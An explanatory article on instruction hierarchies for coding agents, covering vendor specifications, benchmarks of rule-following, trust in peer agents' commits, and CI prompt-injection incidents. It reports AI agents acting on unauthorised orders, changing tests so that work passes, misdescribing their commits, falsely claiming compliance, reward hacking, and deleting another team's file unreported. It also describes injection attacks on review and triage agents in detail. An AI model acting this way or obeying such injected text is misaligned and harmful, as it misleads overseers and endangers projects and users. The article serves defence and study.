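Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document that tells their models how to rank these sources.

### Anthropic's constitution

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude usually trusts Anthropic most among its principals, then operators, then users. The order isn't strict, because users have some entitlements that operators can't remove.

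Instructions from anywhere else count only as information, but Claude shouldn't disregard them. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account when deciding how to do what the user wants. Likewise, Maria's agent can learn from the comment above the sorting line that someone wanted to keep the current order, and it can check the reason given there.

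Claude should be courteous to another person's agent but doesn't have to follow its instructions, and it can become suspicious if that agent is clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. A bossy or mistaken comment isn't enough to justify suspicion, and an agent that distrusted every peer from the start would miss useful warnings.

Tom isn't a principal of Maria's agent either, but his interests still count. The constitution gives the example of a negotiation, where Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. So Maria's agent doesn't have to argue for Tom's export, but it shouldn't break it without saying so.

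An agent should also treat a report from its subagent as information, not as instructions. Suppose Maria's agent sends a subagent to find out what the export needs, and the report ends with "now remove the sorting option". Maria's agent can use the findings without following that instruction. It should decide separately how far to trust the findings. Under the constitution, Claude can trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be more sceptical of unreliable websites.

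Anthropic acknowledges that roles can be ambiguous when several models work together and says it will probably publish more detailed guidance for such settings.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of six levels of authority:

1. Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override.
2. System: other rules that OpenAI sets, which can vary by product or user.
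3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override.
6. No authority: tool output, quoted text, file attachments and the model's own earlier messages.

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes.

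A message from Tom's agent would normally reach Maria's agent as tool output, so it has no authority by default. But someone higher in the chain of command can give authority to text that has none, and often does so implicitly. For example, OpenAI assumes that a user who asks a coding assistant for a feature also wants it to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified this kind of delegation in October 2025. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no further change to the chain of command.

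An agent should ignore written instructions that are clearly unrelated to its task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the agent should ask. In other cases, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer. An AGENTS.md in the current directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder.

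In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but someone has tampered with the page to add an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask, even though the user told it to follow the page, because the user probably didn't know about the change.

### The sorting line under both documents

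Maria asked for `str.lower`, so under both documents her choice overrides the one in AGENTS.md. Her agent can mention the team's rule when it reports back. If she had only asked for sorting that ignores capitals, there would be no conflict, and the agent should follow the file and use `str.casefold`. OpenAI's reason would be that Maria had implicitly delegated authority to the file. The result is the same under Anthropic's constitution, because Claude should respect standards that a principal would expect without stating them, such as staying in the same programming language.

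Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a relevant code comment can carry some of Maria's authority, so "do not change this sort" may start out as an instruction, which her explicit request then overrides. Anthropic's constitution treats the comment only as information. The difference matters most when Maria hasn't addressed the point, for example if a comment contains an instruction to update the project's list of changes after each edit. An agent following the Model Spec would ask whether the instruction is relevant, intended and low-risk, while one following the constitution would ask whether Maria would want it done. The two agents would usually reach the same answer.

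Under either document, the agent should check the comment's claim about the export before changing the line. If the export doesn't use this list, the comment is probably out of date, and the agent can make Maria's change and tell her about the comment. If the export relies on capitals coming first, her change would break it, so the agent should tell her before changing the order.

### When instruction files disagree

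A repository can contain several instruction files, and harnesses differ in how they combine them. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, as it stood in early 2026, describes the process in three steps:

1. Codex reads a personal file from the user's Codex folder.
2. It goes from the top of the repository down to the directory in which it is running, and takes at most one instruction file from each directory. A file named AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md beside it.
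3. It joins the texts in that order. Files closer to the working directory come later and take precedence.

Suppose the top-level instruction file specifies `str.casefold`, while one in the `reports` directory specifies `str.lower`. If Maria starts Codex inside `reports`, it loads both files, and `str.lower` takes precedence. If she starts it in the top-level directory, Codex doesn't load the second file automatically, even if it later edits code in `reports`. Codex also stops adding files at a size limit, 32 KiB by default, so a very long general file can prevent the more specific one from loading.

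Claude Code's documentation from the same period describes a looser arrangement. Claude Code loads any file the organisation has installed for all its users, the user's personal file, and the CLAUDE.md files in the working directory and the directories above it. It adds files from subdirectories when it reads code there. All of these files stay in the context, and the documentation warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. A team therefore can't rely on the closest file taking precedence, and has to remove any contradictions.

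According to the AGENTS.md website, the AGENTS.md file closest to the edited code takes precedence over the others, and an explicit request from the user overrides them all. This makes AGENTS.md a poor place for a rule that Maria must not be able to waive, such as requiring a second person to review every change. The team could put that rule in the system prompt, if it controls one, or configure the repository's host to block unreviewed merges.

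Teams that use both products also have to keep AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md consistent. Otherwise, Maria's and Tom's agents may follow different rules without either person choosing that. The team can keep its shared rules in AGENTS.md and import that file into CLAUDE.md.

### When a peer has changed the file

An instruction file has authority because it states what the people who run the project want, but anyone who can commit to the repository may be able to change it. Suppose the sorting tests keep failing on Tom's branch, and his agent adds a line to AGENTS.md telling agents to skip them. If someone merges the branch without noticing the change, the line will be there when Maria starts work the next day. If she uses Codex, which presents such files as a user's message, the line will look to her agent as if it came from her.

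If Tom's agent had sent the same sentence as a message, Maria's agent would have had no duty to follow it. Putting the sentence in AGENTS.md gave it more authority, although nobody with authority had approved it. The change isn't malicious, and the agent that made it may have thought it was helping, but an attacker can deliberately use the same route for prompt injection.

Neither company's document settles this case. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care when it is unclear who is behind an instruction, and to ask before any action that could have serious consequences. The git history can help the agent judge where an instruction came from. A line that a colleague reviewed and that has been on the main branch for months probably reflects what the team wants. An uncommitted line, or one that exists only on Tom's branch, is closer to a message from his agent.

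Checking the history of every rule would be slow, so the agent should check only the rules that could do damage. It can follow a rule about naming variables without checking. If a rule removes a check or gives agents more freedom, such as permission to skip tests or push straight to the main branch, the agent should find out who added it and when. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar distinction for text in a user's message that is presented as coming from the operator. Claude should be wary of such text if it would permit something Claude wouldn't normally do, and can be less wary if following it would make Claude more cautious.

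That distinction works less well between peers, because a cautious rule can also hinder someone's work. If Tom's agent wrote "never edit the sorting code" into AGENTS.md, obeying the rule wouldn't damage the program, but it would let a peer stop Maria's work. Her agent should tell her about the rule and ask whether it applies.

### How well models follow standing rules

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow a long set of standing instructions during office work. Each of the 65 tasks gives an agent a handbook of 20 to 124 pages and places it in a fictional company with files, email and other services. The requests are short and ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread email according to the handbook. Programs then check what the agent did and whether it avoided what the handbook forbids.

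The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 23.5%. Tasks have 12.7 requirements on average, and missing one fails the run. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed requirement, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%. The best score rose from 21.9% in June to 36.2% in July, so the newest models may do considerably better.

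In one task, the handbook names two people who may authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who is neither of them emails the agent, ordering it to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 did so in every run the researchers examined, revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure to colleagues. In one run it looked for written authorisation from the two named people, found none, and still went ahead. The email came from a colleague without the necessary authority, not from an attacker, and the same would be true of a message from Tom's agent.

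In another task, any expense over $5,000 needs a manager's approval. Claude Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense, but then mistook the analyst for the company's controller and cleared the expense. The agents' final reports didn't help find such errors, because nearly all the failed runs ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. Maria shouldn't treat an agent's statement that it followed AGENTS.md as evidence that it did. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important rules with software outside the model.

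Coding agents may find their own instruction files easier to follow than the benchmark's handbooks, which run from about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. Codex's default limit for instruction files is 32 KiB, or roughly 8,000 tokens of English. The benchmark's rules also barred agents from asking the user for clarification, though coding agents often should ask.

### Conflicts between sources

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations more directly on conflicts between sources. When a user asked for something that the system prompt forbade, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average. When an instruction inside a tool's output interfered with the user's request, they followed the user's request in an average of 69.6% of cases.

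Results varied widely around those averages. When the conflicting instruction was in tool output, Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the user's request every time, while an older Qwen model did so 5.4% of the time. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on system prompts but 61.2% on tool output, so another agent's text may still easily redirect a model that obeys its system prompt.

Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Text in a tool's output changed the format or language of a model's answer about half the time, but models avoided unauthorised actions in 77.7% of cases. When the system prompt banned every tool, models complied 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% when it banned one particular tool. If the same holds for instruction files, a team should name the command it wants agents to avoid instead of writing a broad ban.

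Warning the model not to trust tool output raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the benefit varied widely. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same level and reached only 35.2%.

The benchmark's coding scenarios put the conflicting instruction in a project's README, and the model passes if it doesn't follow it. But OpenAI expects a coding assistant to follow a README when it is relevant. McCauley and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing content that a tool supplies for a task from authority that someone has delegated to govern the task. If the system prompt tells an agent to obey a permission checker, the checker's decisions are binding, but a document doesn't gain the same authority by claiming to contain a decision. The distinction is sound, but the benchmark tests only whether an agent ignores instructions that lack authority.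 An agent could pass these scenarios by ignoring all README instructions, including those it should follow, which would make it annoying to work with.

### Where the process breaks down

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, separate three ways in which a model can end up following the wrong instruction. Maria's agent could make each mistake with the sorting line:

- It forgets that Maria asked for `str.lower`. Kariyappa and Suh call this an identification failure.
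- It remembers her request but decides that the comment outranks it, which is a conflict resolution failure.
- It decides correctly to follow Maria but writes `str.casefold` anyway. This is a realization failure.

To tell whether a model had chosen the wrong instruction or lost track of the rule, the researchers compared three models' written reasoning with their final answers. They also inserted up to eight rounds of unrelated conversation between a rule in the system prompt and a user's request to break it. Failures generally became more common as the number of rounds increased. With no conversation in between, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed on formatting rules by choosing the wrong instruction, but it increasingly lost track of the rule as rounds were added.

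In a smaller test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one round of unrelated conversation and never after eight rounds. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it almost always identified the conflict.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) applies the same three stages to conflicts between two whole tasks. Before any extra training, the six models it tested gave exactly the response the higher-priority task required in 9.7% to 55.0% of cases. When a response matched neither task, the model had usually chosen the right task but done it incorrectly. Some apparent disobedience is therefore ordinary error, although this breakdown excludes responses that carried out the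 wrong task.

Because models notice conflicts better when asked about them directly, Kariyappa and Suh had each model review its draft against the higher-priority instructions and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% across three models and increased the typical response time by 48%. A faster check, which looked for conflicts while the model was answering, increased response time by 17% but couldn't catch mistakes in the answer.

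These were mostly tests of chat conversations, but a coding agent could similarly reread Maria's request and AGENTS.md before it finishes and compare them with its changes. This would catch a forgotten instruction or a wrongly written line, but not a rule that Tom's agent had slipped into AGENTS.md, and it might even make Maria's agent follow that rule more faithfully.

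## When to trust another agent's commits

Most of what a peer agent leaves in a repository is code, and another agent has to decide whether to build on it. Suppose a colleague has merged Maria's change, so the program now ignores capital letters when it sorts, and a test checks that "adams" comes before "Baker". A week later, Tom's agent pushes a branch with one commit. The commit has Tom's name on it, the CI run is green, and the message reads "Add Z-to-A option. Existing order unchanged." Its main edits, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one, are:

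```
- names = sorted(names, key=str.lower)
+ names = sorted(names, reverse=descending)

- assert sort_names(["Baker", "adams"]) == ["adams", "Baker"]
+ assert sort_names(["Baker", "adams"]) == ["Baker", "adams"]
```

Whether to trust this commit is really four questions, and Maria's agent needs different evidence for each.

| Question | Where to look | What Maria's agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change? | Author name, signature, co-author line | Tom's name, and no mention of an agent |
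| Did someone with authority approve it? | The request, the reviews, the branch's rules | Tom asked for a Z-to-A option, but nobody asked for a new default order |
| Does it work? | Tests that the author didn't change | The green run used the rewritten test |
| Is its description true? | The diff | The existing order has changed |

### Who made the change

Git takes a commit's author from a local setting, which can contain any name. A digital signature is harder to fake. It is a code computed from the commit's exact contents with the committer's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it against the commit. A valid signature shows that a person or program had access to the private key. If Tom's agent runs on his laptop and signs with his key, its commits carry his valid signature even if he has never read them.

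Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, couldn't rely on account names to identify agents' pull requests. They looked instead for text that a product adds, such as Claude Code's co-author line, or, for some products, an account that only the vendor controls. They didn't accept a branch name alone, since users can choose any name. Of 4.56 million candidates, 38% failed this test, nearly always because the branch name was the only clue.

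If Tom's commit doesn't name an agent, that is weak evidence that Tom wrote it himself. A team can make authorship clearer by giving each agent its own account and signing key, and having the agent name the person who made the request.

### Who authorised it

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes carrying out a change from having the authority to accept its risks. Its example is a shop's order system in which "cancelled" covers both orders that customers cancel and orders that close because nobody paid in time. An agent can quickly add an "expired" status throughout the code. But someone has to decide what happens if a payment arrives after the order expires, and that decision may require both the person responsible for orders and the person responsible for payments.

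GitHub lets a project require approvals and passing checks before anyone merges into the main branch. It can also require a review from the owners of particular files, who are listed in a CODEOWNERS file. Wang and Liu point out that the number of approvals can be misleading, because one person may be able to override all of them. A safety team whose approval nobody can waive is a more independent check.

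GitHub puts further limits on the coding agent it runs itself, Copilot. Its documentation in 2025 described these defaults:

- Copilot could push only to branches made for its own work, and never straight to the main branch.
- It couldn't approve or merge a pull request. Where a project required approvals, the person who had asked Copilot for the change couldn't supply one either.
- The project's automated workflows didn't run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access allowed it.

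Without the rule that stops people from approving changes they asked Copilot to write, Maria could request a change and approve it herself, and nobody else would have looked at it.

An agent that Tom runs on his laptop isn't subject to these limits, because it uses Tom's permissions. If Maria's agent opens a pull request from her account and Tom's agent approves it from his, GitHub records that Tom approved Maria's work. A team that wants a person to approve changes therefore has to keep its agents from using accounts that can approve them.

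An approval should also apply only to the version the reviewer saw. GitHub can discard approvals when new commits arrive. *Position* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared record of a project's decisions that would tie each approval and test result to an exact version.

### What a green CI run shows

A green run shows that the pipeline's commands finished without reporting a failure on one version of the code. This is better evidence than an agent's statement that everything works, but its strength depends on which commands ran. Tom's agent reversed the expected order in the test, so the run shows only that the new code matches the new test.

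An agent can also change the pipeline that checks its commits. On GitHub, a pull request can edit the file that defines the checks, and the checks on that pull request usually run from the edited version. GitHub also reports a job as successful if it was skipped because of a condition in that file.

Agents sometimes cheat on a task to pass an automated check, which is called reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The rate is probably much lower in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the real coding sessions it examined.

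Changing a test is often legitimate, since a new feature needs new tests and an intended change in behaviour makes some old ones wrong. Maria's agent can find out which kind of change this is in three steps:

1. It lists every test, test setting and pipeline file that the branch changes.
2. It runs the main branch's tests on the new code. The old sorting test fails, because "Baker" now comes before "adams".
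3. It runs the branch's new tests on the old code. A test of a new feature should fail there, and one that passes isn't testing the feature. Tom's branch has no test of the `descending` option at all.

The failure in step 2 would also occur if someone had decided to change the order, so it doesn't prove that the commit is wrong. Maria's agent can ask whether anyone made that decision. The agent should run these tests in a container without passwords or access keys, since it doesn't yet know what the code does.

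Tests that nobody has altered can miss a serious fault too. In a hypothetical case from Wang, Hao and colleagues, a company is replacing credentials that give access to everything with permissions limited to each task. An agent working from an old branch adds a new connection using one of the broad credentials. The tests pass because they replace the real permission system with a mock that allows every request. The agent hasn't cheated, and its code does what its user wanted. A reviewer would have to know about the company's earlier decision to see the problem.

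### Whether the description is true

Tom's agent wrote that the existing order was unchanged, but the diff shows that it changed. The agent may have believed what it wrote. It may have looked only at the option it was adding and assumed the failing test was outdated.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete or concealing ongoing errors, in 1.8% of sessions. Milder errors are probably more common, judging by the false reports of compliance in Panavas and colleagues' office tasks.

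*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that links features of agents' pull request descriptions to how much human reviewers engage and whether the change gets merged. Better descriptions may accompany better code, so the link doesn't show that the wording influenced reviewers.

Vaid's experiments give more direct evidence that a label can influence an agent. Some varied only whether a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled accepted, and most copied one labeled rejected. These agents were doing tasks, not reviewing code, so a reviewing agent might be harder to sway. Still, Maria's agent could sensibly read the diff and write its own sentence about what the change does before reading the commit message. Here it would write "replaces case-insensitive sorting with Python's default", which would obviously contradict the message.

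### Agents that review agents

If Maria's agent finds a review on Tom's branch, another agent may well have written it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined the same 33,596 pull requests from popular projects that Subramanian and colleagues used to study conflicts. About 61% had no recorded review, though a maintainer may have read some of them without leaving a comment. Of the 12,975 with a review, only agents reviewed 59%, only people reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%.

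Selvanayagam and Ghaleb looked beyond popular projects and found that 8.8% of 2.83 million agent pull requests had an AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 pull requests, while 45,269 had a review from a different product. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own pull requests that had an AI review, while other products did almost all the AI reviews of Claude Code's work.

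Comment counts don't suggest that products go easy on their own work when they review it. Three of the four products that both write and review code averaged 58% to 65% more comments on their own pull requests than on other products'. But a few heavily commented pull requests caused most of that difference, and the study didn't measure whether the comments were right. A reviewer could leave ten comments about style and miss a change in sorting order.

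There is some evidence that models overrate their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and in research tasks the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Reviewing a pull request is a different job, and tests can settle some disputes about code but not about a research plan. The result is still a good reason not to count a model's approval of its own code as a second opinion. A different vendor's model may miss different mistakes, but Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data can't show whether it catches more.

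Human review doesn't fully solve this, because the reviewer may rely on an agent's account of the change. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists analysed data with a coding agent. At several points they had to choose between two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would argue for. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When they justified their choices afterwards, only 15% mentioned the agent. Neither option was wrong, so this doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad commit. But if Tom approves the sorting change after his agent explains it, his approval may add little to the agent's own judgment.

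People's attention is also limited. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code by people. A team can't review every commit as closely as possible, so it needs a way to decide which ones to examine most carefully.

### The case for ignoring the author

One answer is to judge only the change. Code does the same thing whoever wrote it, so Tom's commit would be just as wrong if the project's best programmer had made it. The author is also hard to identify, as 38% of the candidates could not be attributed. A rule that trusted particular products would favour any commit with the right co-author line, even if that line was false.

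Knowing who wrote an edit can also make an agent's judgement worse, as happened in ParallACT when agents could see each edit's author. If models also prefer their own output, hiding the author might make their reviews fairer.

Checking a commit isn't enough to decide whether to trust it, because tests cover only some of a program's behaviour. An agent that set out to pass the tests may have left faults in the parts they don't cover, so two commits can pass every check even though one is much more likely to contain a hidden shortcut.

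### The case for using the author's record

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The reward-hacking benchmark in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which each model cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%.

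One of the scenarios resembles work in a shared codebase. An agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

Suppose these rates applied to commits, and a team had a check that caught 70% of cheating and never raised a false alarm. Out of 1,000 commits by a model that cheats 4.1% of the time, 41 would involve cheating. The check would catch about 29 of them and miss about 12. About 971 commits would pass, and about 1.3% of those would still involve cheating.

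For a model that cheats 50.9% of the time, the same check would catch 356 of 509 cases and miss 153. Only 644 commits would pass, and about 24% of them would involve cheating. In general, if a model cheats at rate *p* and the check catches a share *c* of cases, the chance that remains after a pass is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*).

Both commits passed the same check, but one is almost 19 times as likely to involve cheating. The check would have to catch nearly 99% of the second model's cheating to lower that likelihood to 1.3%. Running the same check again wouldn't help, because it would probably miss the same cases. A different kind of check, such as running the main branch's old tests, might catch some of them.

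The numbers themselves shouldn't guide decisions. Gray Swan chose its scenarios to study cheating, so the rate in Tom's daily work could be far lower. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which would leave 0.4% to 2.5% after a pass. The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and catch rates are hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the cheating that a check missed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds for this reason. If the check caught only 30%, the two results would be 2.9% and 42%.

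A record also goes out of date quickly and may not carry over to another project. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5, so a record for "Claude" would mean little. A model with a good record might also behave badly in a repository that already contains accepted shortcuts. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. When agents that had seen one moved to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Rejecting a cheat doesn't fully solve the problem, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. A team would do better to keep rejected shortcuts out of what its agents read.

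### What the record should cover

An agent's record on one kind of work may be weak evidence about its work on another. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding which evidence matters in a given case. The title refers to a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out that anyone who runs a program also relies on the tools that built it, which they usually can't inspect. Similarly, an agent that builds on another's code relies on every agent that contributed to it.

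The framework starts with who is relying on the agent: a developer, another agent or an organisation. It then asks how much control a person keeps, and whether the work will outlast the session that produced it. The answers determine which of five properties need the most evidence:

- Functional adequacy: the change does what the task required.
- Contextual groundedness: it fits the project's code and rules.
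- Verifiability: others can check it and trace its assumptions.
- Stability: the agent would do much the same if it ran again.
- Failure impact: how bad a mistake would be, and how easily someone could notice and undo it.

Pranav V and colleagues give the example of a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If an agent commits it without review, the possible damage matters more, because a subtle fault may go unnoticed until the program fails in use. Tom's Z-to-A option would need less evidence on a trial branch than in the nightly export to another company's system.

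They also suggest attaching a short record to work that passes between agents, listing who produced it, the evidence for it and anything unresolved. For Tom's commit, an honest record might read "CI passed after I changed one existing test; I haven't checked who relies on the current order." That would have led Maria's agent straight to the problem. But the record could be as wrong as the commit message, because the same agent would write both. The record would be more reliable if the CI system filled in the test results and the list of changed tests.

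The framework is a proposal, and its creators haven't tested whether it leads to better decisions, but it suggests a reasonable compromise between the two approaches. An agent can use the author's record and the possible damage to decide how much to check a commit, then use the results of those checks to decide whether to accept it. A poor record would then slow Tom's agent down but wouldn't get good code rejected. A good record wouldn't help this commit, because the diff contradicts the commit message. Maria's agent should ask about the sorting order before it builds on the branch.

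## Prompt injection through code and CI

Tom's agent changed the sorting order by mistake, but an attacker can put text in a repository to steer the agents that read it. The model reads that text in the same context as Maria's request. The harness can mark where each piece came from, and the model is trained to give some sources more weight, but it may still follow a sentence in a file as if Maria had typed it.

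The text can be in anything the agent reads, even a library that the project downloads.

An agent in a CI pipeline is more exposed than one on Maria's laptop. Her agent starts when she asks it to, but some projects run an agent whenever someone opens an issue or pull request. On a public project, that can be anyone with a GitHub account. The pipeline may also hold credentials for changing the repository or publishing releases, and often nobody is watching while the agent works. This arrangement is common. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper count more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's tool for running Claude Code on GitHub.

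### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began opening pull requests on well-known projects to break into their CI pipelines. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, a claim with no other source. Sharma (2026) investigated the campaign for the security company StepSecurity and, in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog. The account ran its own code in at least four of them.

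Most of these attacks exploited automated jobs rather than steering an AI. The jobs ran material from a stranger's pull request with the project's own permissions. Trivy, a widely used security scanner, suffered the worst damage. The attacker stole a credential from one of its CI jobs and used it to make the repository private and delete years of releases.

One attack did target an agent. The project ambient-code/platform had a Claude-based reviewer that read the CLAUDE.md file in each pull request as its project instructions. hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that replaced 109 lines of that file with instructions for the reviewer to alter the README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

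The reviewer, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the attempt and refused. It opened its review with a security warning and pointed out that every later Claude Code session would load the same instructions if someone merged the file. The reviewer also refused to follow the instructions in a second pull request, which were disguised as ordinary review guidelines.

The project had also limited the reviewer's tools to reading pull requests, listing issues and posting comments, so even a misled reviewer couldn't have edited or committed anything. It could still have posted the false approval, and the model's judgement was the only protection against that part of the attack.

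### What held at Datadog

Hamsen and colleagues at Datadog, a monitoring software company, describe two attacks on the company's repositories on 27 February. The first exploited a CI job that ran part of a pull request's text as a command. That job did not involve an AI agent. A separate AI system that checks Datadog's pull requests raised an alert 33 seconds after the attacker opened this one, but the command had already run. That command failed, but a second attempt 18 minutes later worked.

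The attacker managed only to add a harmless commit on a new branch. Datadog's settings required a pull request for any change to the main branch, prevented automated jobs from creating or approving pull requests, and restricted who could change the tags that mark releases. The job also had no access to important credentials.

About two hours later, the same account opened two issues in another Datadog repository, where a Claude-based agent assigns new issues to teams. In both, the account told the agent to ignore its instructions. In one issue it asked the agent to relabel every open issue, and in the other it asked the agent to change the required reviewers in the CODEOWNERS file. The agent refused both times.

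The attacker's text referred to specific warnings in the agent's prompt, probably because the job's definition was public. A project therefore can't rely on keeping such warnings secret. Hamsen and colleagues also found that even if the agent had obeyed, it couldn't have reached sensitive credentials or added code to the repository.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. In December 2025, its maintainers added a Claude-based agent to answer and sort new issues. Anyone could start this agent by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run any command. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) reports testing this setup on a copy of the repository. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, followed his injected text in every attempt.

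According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent's job could only read the repository and write to issues. But it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later runs, with the nightly job that published new versions. Someone who could run code in the agent's job could tamper with the cache and then steal the publishing credentials from the nightly job.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January and published it on 9 February, after getting no useful reply to the report or several later messages. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which developers install packages. On 17 February, someone used the npm credential that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers.

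Developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). A researcher quoted there judged the impact low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installer didn't start it. The attacker could have used the same stolen credential to publish something harmful.

There is good evidence that the attack began with the issue-sorting agent. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of GitHub activity and found that on 28 January an outsider had opened an issue with an injection in its title. The injection resembled one from Khan's test repository, which had been public. Khan had noticed signs of tampering in Cline's nightly job from 31 January onwards. He published before Bargury's discovery, and called the agent the most obvious way in but couldn't be sure.

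It isn't clear why Cline's agent obeyed when the other two refused. The ambient-code reviewer ran a newer model. The attacks also differed. The text at Datadog was an open instruction to disobey, while the text at Cline looked like an ordinary part of the job.

### How often models resist

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reports that GPT-5-Codex scored 0.98 for ignoring injections during coding tasks. Some of the attacks were meant to make the model abandon its task, and others to make it print a particular phrase later. Its predecessor, codex-1, also scored 0.98, so the test didn't distinguish between the two models.

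OpenAI has since moved to harder tests, with injections written by GPT-Red, a model trained to find successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of attacks hidden in material from tools succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model resisted 99.79% of attacks in September 2026, so about 0.21% succeeded. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so they may do less well against attackers that use different methods.

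Anthropic's models have improved as well. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. An adaptive attack changes in response to what the model does.

These rates depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports several rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

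If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%. Real attempts aren't independent, though. At Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8%, the same formula would predict near-certain success within 200 attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6%. Some attacks keep failing however often an attacker repeats them, so changing the attack works better.

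### The dispute over auto mode

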